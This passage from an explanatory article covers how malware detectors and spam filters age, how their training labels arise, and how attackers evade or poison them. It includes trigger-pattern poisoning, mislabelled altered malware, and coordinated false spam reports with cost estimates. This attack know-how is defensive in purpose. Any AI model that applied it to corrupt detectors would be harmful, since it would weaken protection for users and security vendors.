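| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Time order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The researchers estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malware, so the middle row is the realistic one. The last row looks excellent only because of its high share of malware. If 90% of the test apps are malware, a detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95.

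Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for testing malware classifiers. Every training example should be older than every test example, the test set should contain a realistic share of malware, and the malicious and harmless examples should come from the same period. If all the malware is from 2014 and the harmless apps are from 2016, a model can score well by detecting which apps use functions that Android added in 2015.

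They also proposed a measure of how well a detector lasts, the area under time. For scores f(1) to f(N) in N successive months, it is

AUT = Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2(N − 1),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.7. Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features reached 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, but DREBIN was better for the first few months. An owner who retrains every quarter might reasonably choose the detector that ages faster.

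The gap between random and time-ordered test scores can reflect duplicated files as well as ageing. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) tested a network that sorts malware into families from pictures of the files. The network was right 45.4% of the time on random splits and 20.6% on a time-ordered split. But 17% to 18% of the test pictures in the random splits had a near-copy in the training set, compared with 2.3% in the time-ordered split, so some of the higher score probably came from memorisation.

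### How fast detectors age

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. The results for boosted trees are typical of the four models they tried:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
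| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate fell as the detector aged. An owner who judged the detector by complaints would think it was improving, because people complain about blocked apps but rarely learn about the malware that got through.

Other measurements of drift vary a lot. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an Android detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. According to *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a model using EMBER features fell only from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

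The choice of dataset may matter as much as the detector. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences in performance between two widely used Android collections that cover the same period. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, updated a range of Android detectors every month. Despite the updates, every detector lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points of F1 a month for 30 months on the recent Hypercube collection. On two of the three older collections, the detectors they tried mostly held steady or improved. There is no general figure for how long a detector keeps performing well, so an owner has to measure it on their own traffic.

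### Choosing which files to label

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh, labelled files, but labels cost money. Kaspersky alone counted 815,735 new malicious Android installation packages in 2025, more than 2,200 a day, while an analyst can reverse-engineer only a few files a day.

One way to reduce retraining is to do it only when the files have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns what most files in a period look like and counts the outliers. It retrains when the ratio of outliers to ordinary files shifts. This required far fewer new models than retraining at every interval but was slightly less accurate. It was much more accurate than never retraining.

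Another way to save work is to label fewer files. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) had experts label only a small, informative selection, such as the files the model was least certain about. They retrained the model on those files, let it label the remaining files it was confident about, and trained it again. This cut manual labelling by up to 90% and detected malware about as well as labelling everything. They tested the method against natural drift, not against an attacker. If an attacker made a malicious file that the model confidently classified as harmless, the file would also be labelled harmless in the next training set, without anyone looking at it.

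Drift detectors instead choose files for experts that are unlike anything in the training data. CADE compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers, arranged so that malicious files cluster in one place and harmless files in another. It flags a file as drifting if the file is unusually far from the centres of both groups.

Transcendent compares how well a file fits its group with how well the training examples fit theirs. If the classifier labels a file harmless, and only 20 of 1,000 harmless training files fit the harmless group as badly as this one does, the file's credibility is 0.02. Transcendent multiplies this by 1 minus the same fraction, calculated for the malicious group, and sends the files with the lowest products to an analyst.

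These rankings are better than chance, but not by much. Herzog and colleagues used each of 16 scoring methods to choose 400 apps a month for analysts. The best method's selection contained 30.6% of the classifier's mistakes that month, compared with 11.7% for a random selection and 18.0% for CADE's own score. Among the 1% of apps that CADE ranked as most typical, the classifier was wrong about 16.8%, twice its overall error rate. A drift detector can therefore rank a file as typical even when the classifier gets it wrong, and attackers want to make this kind of file.

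### Attacking the drift detector as well

A malicious file that gets past the classifier can still be caught if the drift detector sends it to an analyst. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks that had to evade both. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, built substitute models from it, and looked for one change that would work on every malicious file. The change could only raise feature values, since lowering them might break the program.

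Bigger changes worked better against the classifier alone, raising the success rate on Windows files from about 78% to 100%. With CADE in place, success could fall as the change grew, because extreme feature values looked unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent gave less protection against extreme values because it measures how far a file is from the line between harmless and malicious files. A file far on the harmless side therefore fits well, however odd it is.

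The analysts in this experiment looked at the 500 most unusual files of a month. That was 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android apps, a far larger share than a company that receives millions of files could review. The attacks also changed feature vectors rather than working programs. These two simplifications bias the success rates in opposite directions, so the rates are a poor guide to real ones, but the effect of size on CADE should also hold in practice.

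### Where labels come from

Besides trying to evade the current model, an attacker can try to corrupt the data or labels used to retrain it. Researchers call this poisoning. It needn't involve a break-in, because security companies collect training files from public scanners such as VirusTotal. Anyone can upload files to these scanners, so the defence depends largely on the labels.

Most malware labels come from votes by antivirus products. A common rule in Android research counts an app as malicious if at least four of the products on VirusTotal flag it, and as harmless if none do. Pendlebury and colleagues threw out the apps in between, about 13% of their source collection. *MH-1M* (2025) recommends the same threshold after comparing how well boosted trees performed on data labeled with thresholds from one to eight votes. Good performance on this test doesn't guarantee correct labels, because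 a model can also score well by learning the antivirus products' shared mistakes.

Antivirus products share mistakes, and a tool that merges their verdicts repeats them, as *AndroTruth* (2025) points out about the names of malware families. Verdicts also change, and earlier research that Pendlebury and colleagues relied on found that they take about a year to settle. If every product misses a new malicious file, a rule that labels files by these verdicts will mark it harmless until the products begin to detect it, as they did with the challenge files in EMBER2024.

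Platforms that filter posts and messages get labels from user reports and paid reviewers. Reviewers are usually more careful, but they mostly see flagged or reported posts, so harmful posts that everyone missed don't become training examples.

### Half a percent of wrong labels

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026) measures what happens when altered malware enters the training data with the wrong label. The researchers trained boosted trees on harmless programs and malware from 17 families, then added malware that automated tools had altered to avoid detection. This altered malware made up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data, and they labelled some of it harmless. They trained 99 versions of the model, one for each combination of the amount of altered malware and the share of it labelled harmless, and tested each on other altered files.

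The model missed 26.1% of the altered test files before the poisoning and 92.8% when mislabeled altered files made up 0.5% of its training data. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

Evasion rose at every amount tested when a fifth or more of the altered files were mislabelled. When a tenth or fewer were mislabelled, evasion nearly always fell, as in ordinary adversarial training.

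The experiment imitates a plausible chain of events. An attacker releases altered malware, some other classifier wrongly calls it harmless, and a company trains on that verdict. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's systems. But the 92.8% is close to a worst case, for several reasons:

- Every altered file had to fool whatever did the labelling. The best antivirus products mostly resisted these files. In an earlier test of one of the tools, the average number of products that flagged a file fell only from about 47 to about 35, and a rule that needs four or five votes would still call such a file malicious.
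- The altered files in training and testing came from the same tools and the same families. The model may simply have learned that the tools' traces mean "harmless", which would help an attacker only with files made the same way.
- The 17 families were not very varied. On a broader collection, the model without poisoning already missed 72.9% of altered files, so poisoning had less left to break.
- The researchers didn't check that the altered files still ran.

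A criminal who got a few thousand files past every major scanner for long enough to affect a vendor's training would already have a very good evasion method, and poisoning would mainly make it last longer.

Kozák and Jureček (2025) found much smaller effects in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*. They replaced part of a training set with either malware disguised as harmless software or harmless programs modified to look malicious, apparently keeping the true labels, and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. With several tools combined and 10% of the data contaminated, detection was 83.9% when the added files were harmless programs and 86.1% when they were malware. With one tool at a time, detection ranged from 59.6% to 63.8%, against 62.4% without poisoning, so some poisoned models did better than the clean one.

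The headline numbers make the two studies seem to conflict more than they do. Kozák and Jureček tested their models on ordinary files, where poisoning hardly affected performance in the 2026 experiment either. Performance collapsed only on altered malware, which the earlier study didn't include in its tests. A more useful result is that poisoning with harmless files can do at least as much damage as poisoning with malware. Because those files really are harmless, a vendor who checks them will find nothing to correct.

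Yang and colleagues tried a more targeted version of this. Their attacker put the same pattern into many harmless files, which were correctly labeled harmless, so that the model would later classify malware carrying the pattern as harmless too. With a small pattern on Android, 4,000 poisoned files raised the attack's success rate against the classifier from 72% to 88%. With a large pattern, the attack already worked about 98% of the time without poisoning, so poisoning could add little. More poisoned files could backfire when CADE was in use, because the retrained CADE moved files with the pattern away from the other harmless ones.

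### False reports

Labels from users are easier to corrupt than antivirus votes, since a report takes one click. A small number of false reports is enough to change how the word-counting spam filter from the beginning treats a word. Suppose the filter trains on 100,000 legitimate and 100,000 spam messages, and a shop's name occurs in 200 of the legitimate ones and 10 of the spam. Its weight is log(10/200), or about −3, so the name helps a message get through. A rival then gets people to report 150 of the shop's newsletters as spam. The name now occurs in 160 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, and its weight is about +1.2.

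The false reports affect fewer than 0.1% of the training messages, and the filter would judge nearly everything else as before. Rare features are easy to corrupt because there are few correctly labelled examples to offset the wrong ones. This is probably also why so few mislabelled files were enough in the malware experiment.

Spammers can also use the same method in reverse, by sending their adverts to mailboxes they control and marking them as legitimate. If each account counts once, 150 reports need 150 accounts. Verification codes for that many Meta accounts would cost about $12 at the average price in the Cambridge study. Attackers who want a post removed may not need to wait for retraining, because some platforms could hide a post automatically once enough people report it.

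A platform can give less weight to reports from new accounts or from accounts whose earlier reports were wrong, and can count a burst of reports from connected accounts as one. But this also reduces the influence of new users who report real abuse, and some bursts are genuine, since many people will report a shocking video at once. It is safer to use reports only to choose what reviewers look at, and to have the reviewers supply the labels. This takes reviewers' time, which an attacker can waste with false reports.

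### Words that change faster than the filter

People who expect a filter to block a word start using another one, such as "unalive" for "kill". A word-counting filter has no weight for a word that was not in its training data. If it takes a month to collect examples, label them and retrain, and people drop the new word after two months, the filter can catch the new word for only half the time it is in use.

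A classifier that takes a written policy as input shortens the delay, because somebody can add the new word to the policy the same day, though a person still has to notice the word first. Adding it can also cause more false alarms, since people use "unalive" to talk about grief or suicide prevention, often because they fear a filter would block the ordinary word.

Old tricks can also come back, as overused words did in the 2004 spam game. If an owner drops the oldest examples to keep training quick, the new model may no longer detect an old disguise when an attacker reuses it.

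### What the countermeasures cost

Checking labels by hand is the most direct defence, and it turns an attacker's altered files into useful training examples, but companies are trying to reduce this work. An automatic alternative is to discard training examples that look unusual. Kozák and Jureček describe a study in which researchers attacked a simple classifier that discarded the most unusual 15% of its training data. The attack contaminated 15% of the data and still succeeded 91% of the time. Discarding unusual files also removes the first examples of new malware, which a drifting detector needs most.

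Waiting a year gives antivirus votes time to settle, but detectors can become much less accurate in that time. On Hypercube, they lost roughly 10 to 19 points of F1 a year even with correct labels every month. A vendor could accept "malicious" labels at once and wait only before trusting "harmless" ones, since early votes more often miss malware than flag harmless files. But then the newest files in the training set would all be malware. This breaks Pendlebury and colleagues' rule that malicious and harmless files should come from the same period, and the model could learn to flag new software in general.

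Staged release means trying a new model on part of the traffic before everyone depends on it. The new model can first score traffic without blocking any, as Anthropic's final classifier system did for a month, while reviewers check cases where it disagrees with the old one. This protects well against a model that suddenly blocks a popular program, but poorly against targeted poisoning, because the two models agree on ordinary files and the attacker can wait until the release is complete before using the altered files. Each stage also delays protection against whatever prompted the retraining.

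To catch that kind of poisoning, the owner needs a separate test set of altered malware, with labels that people have checked and no files from public upload services. In the 2026 experiment, such a test would have shown evasion rising from 26% to 93% before the model reached customers. The test set also needs a continuing supply of newly altered files, because attackers will change their tools.
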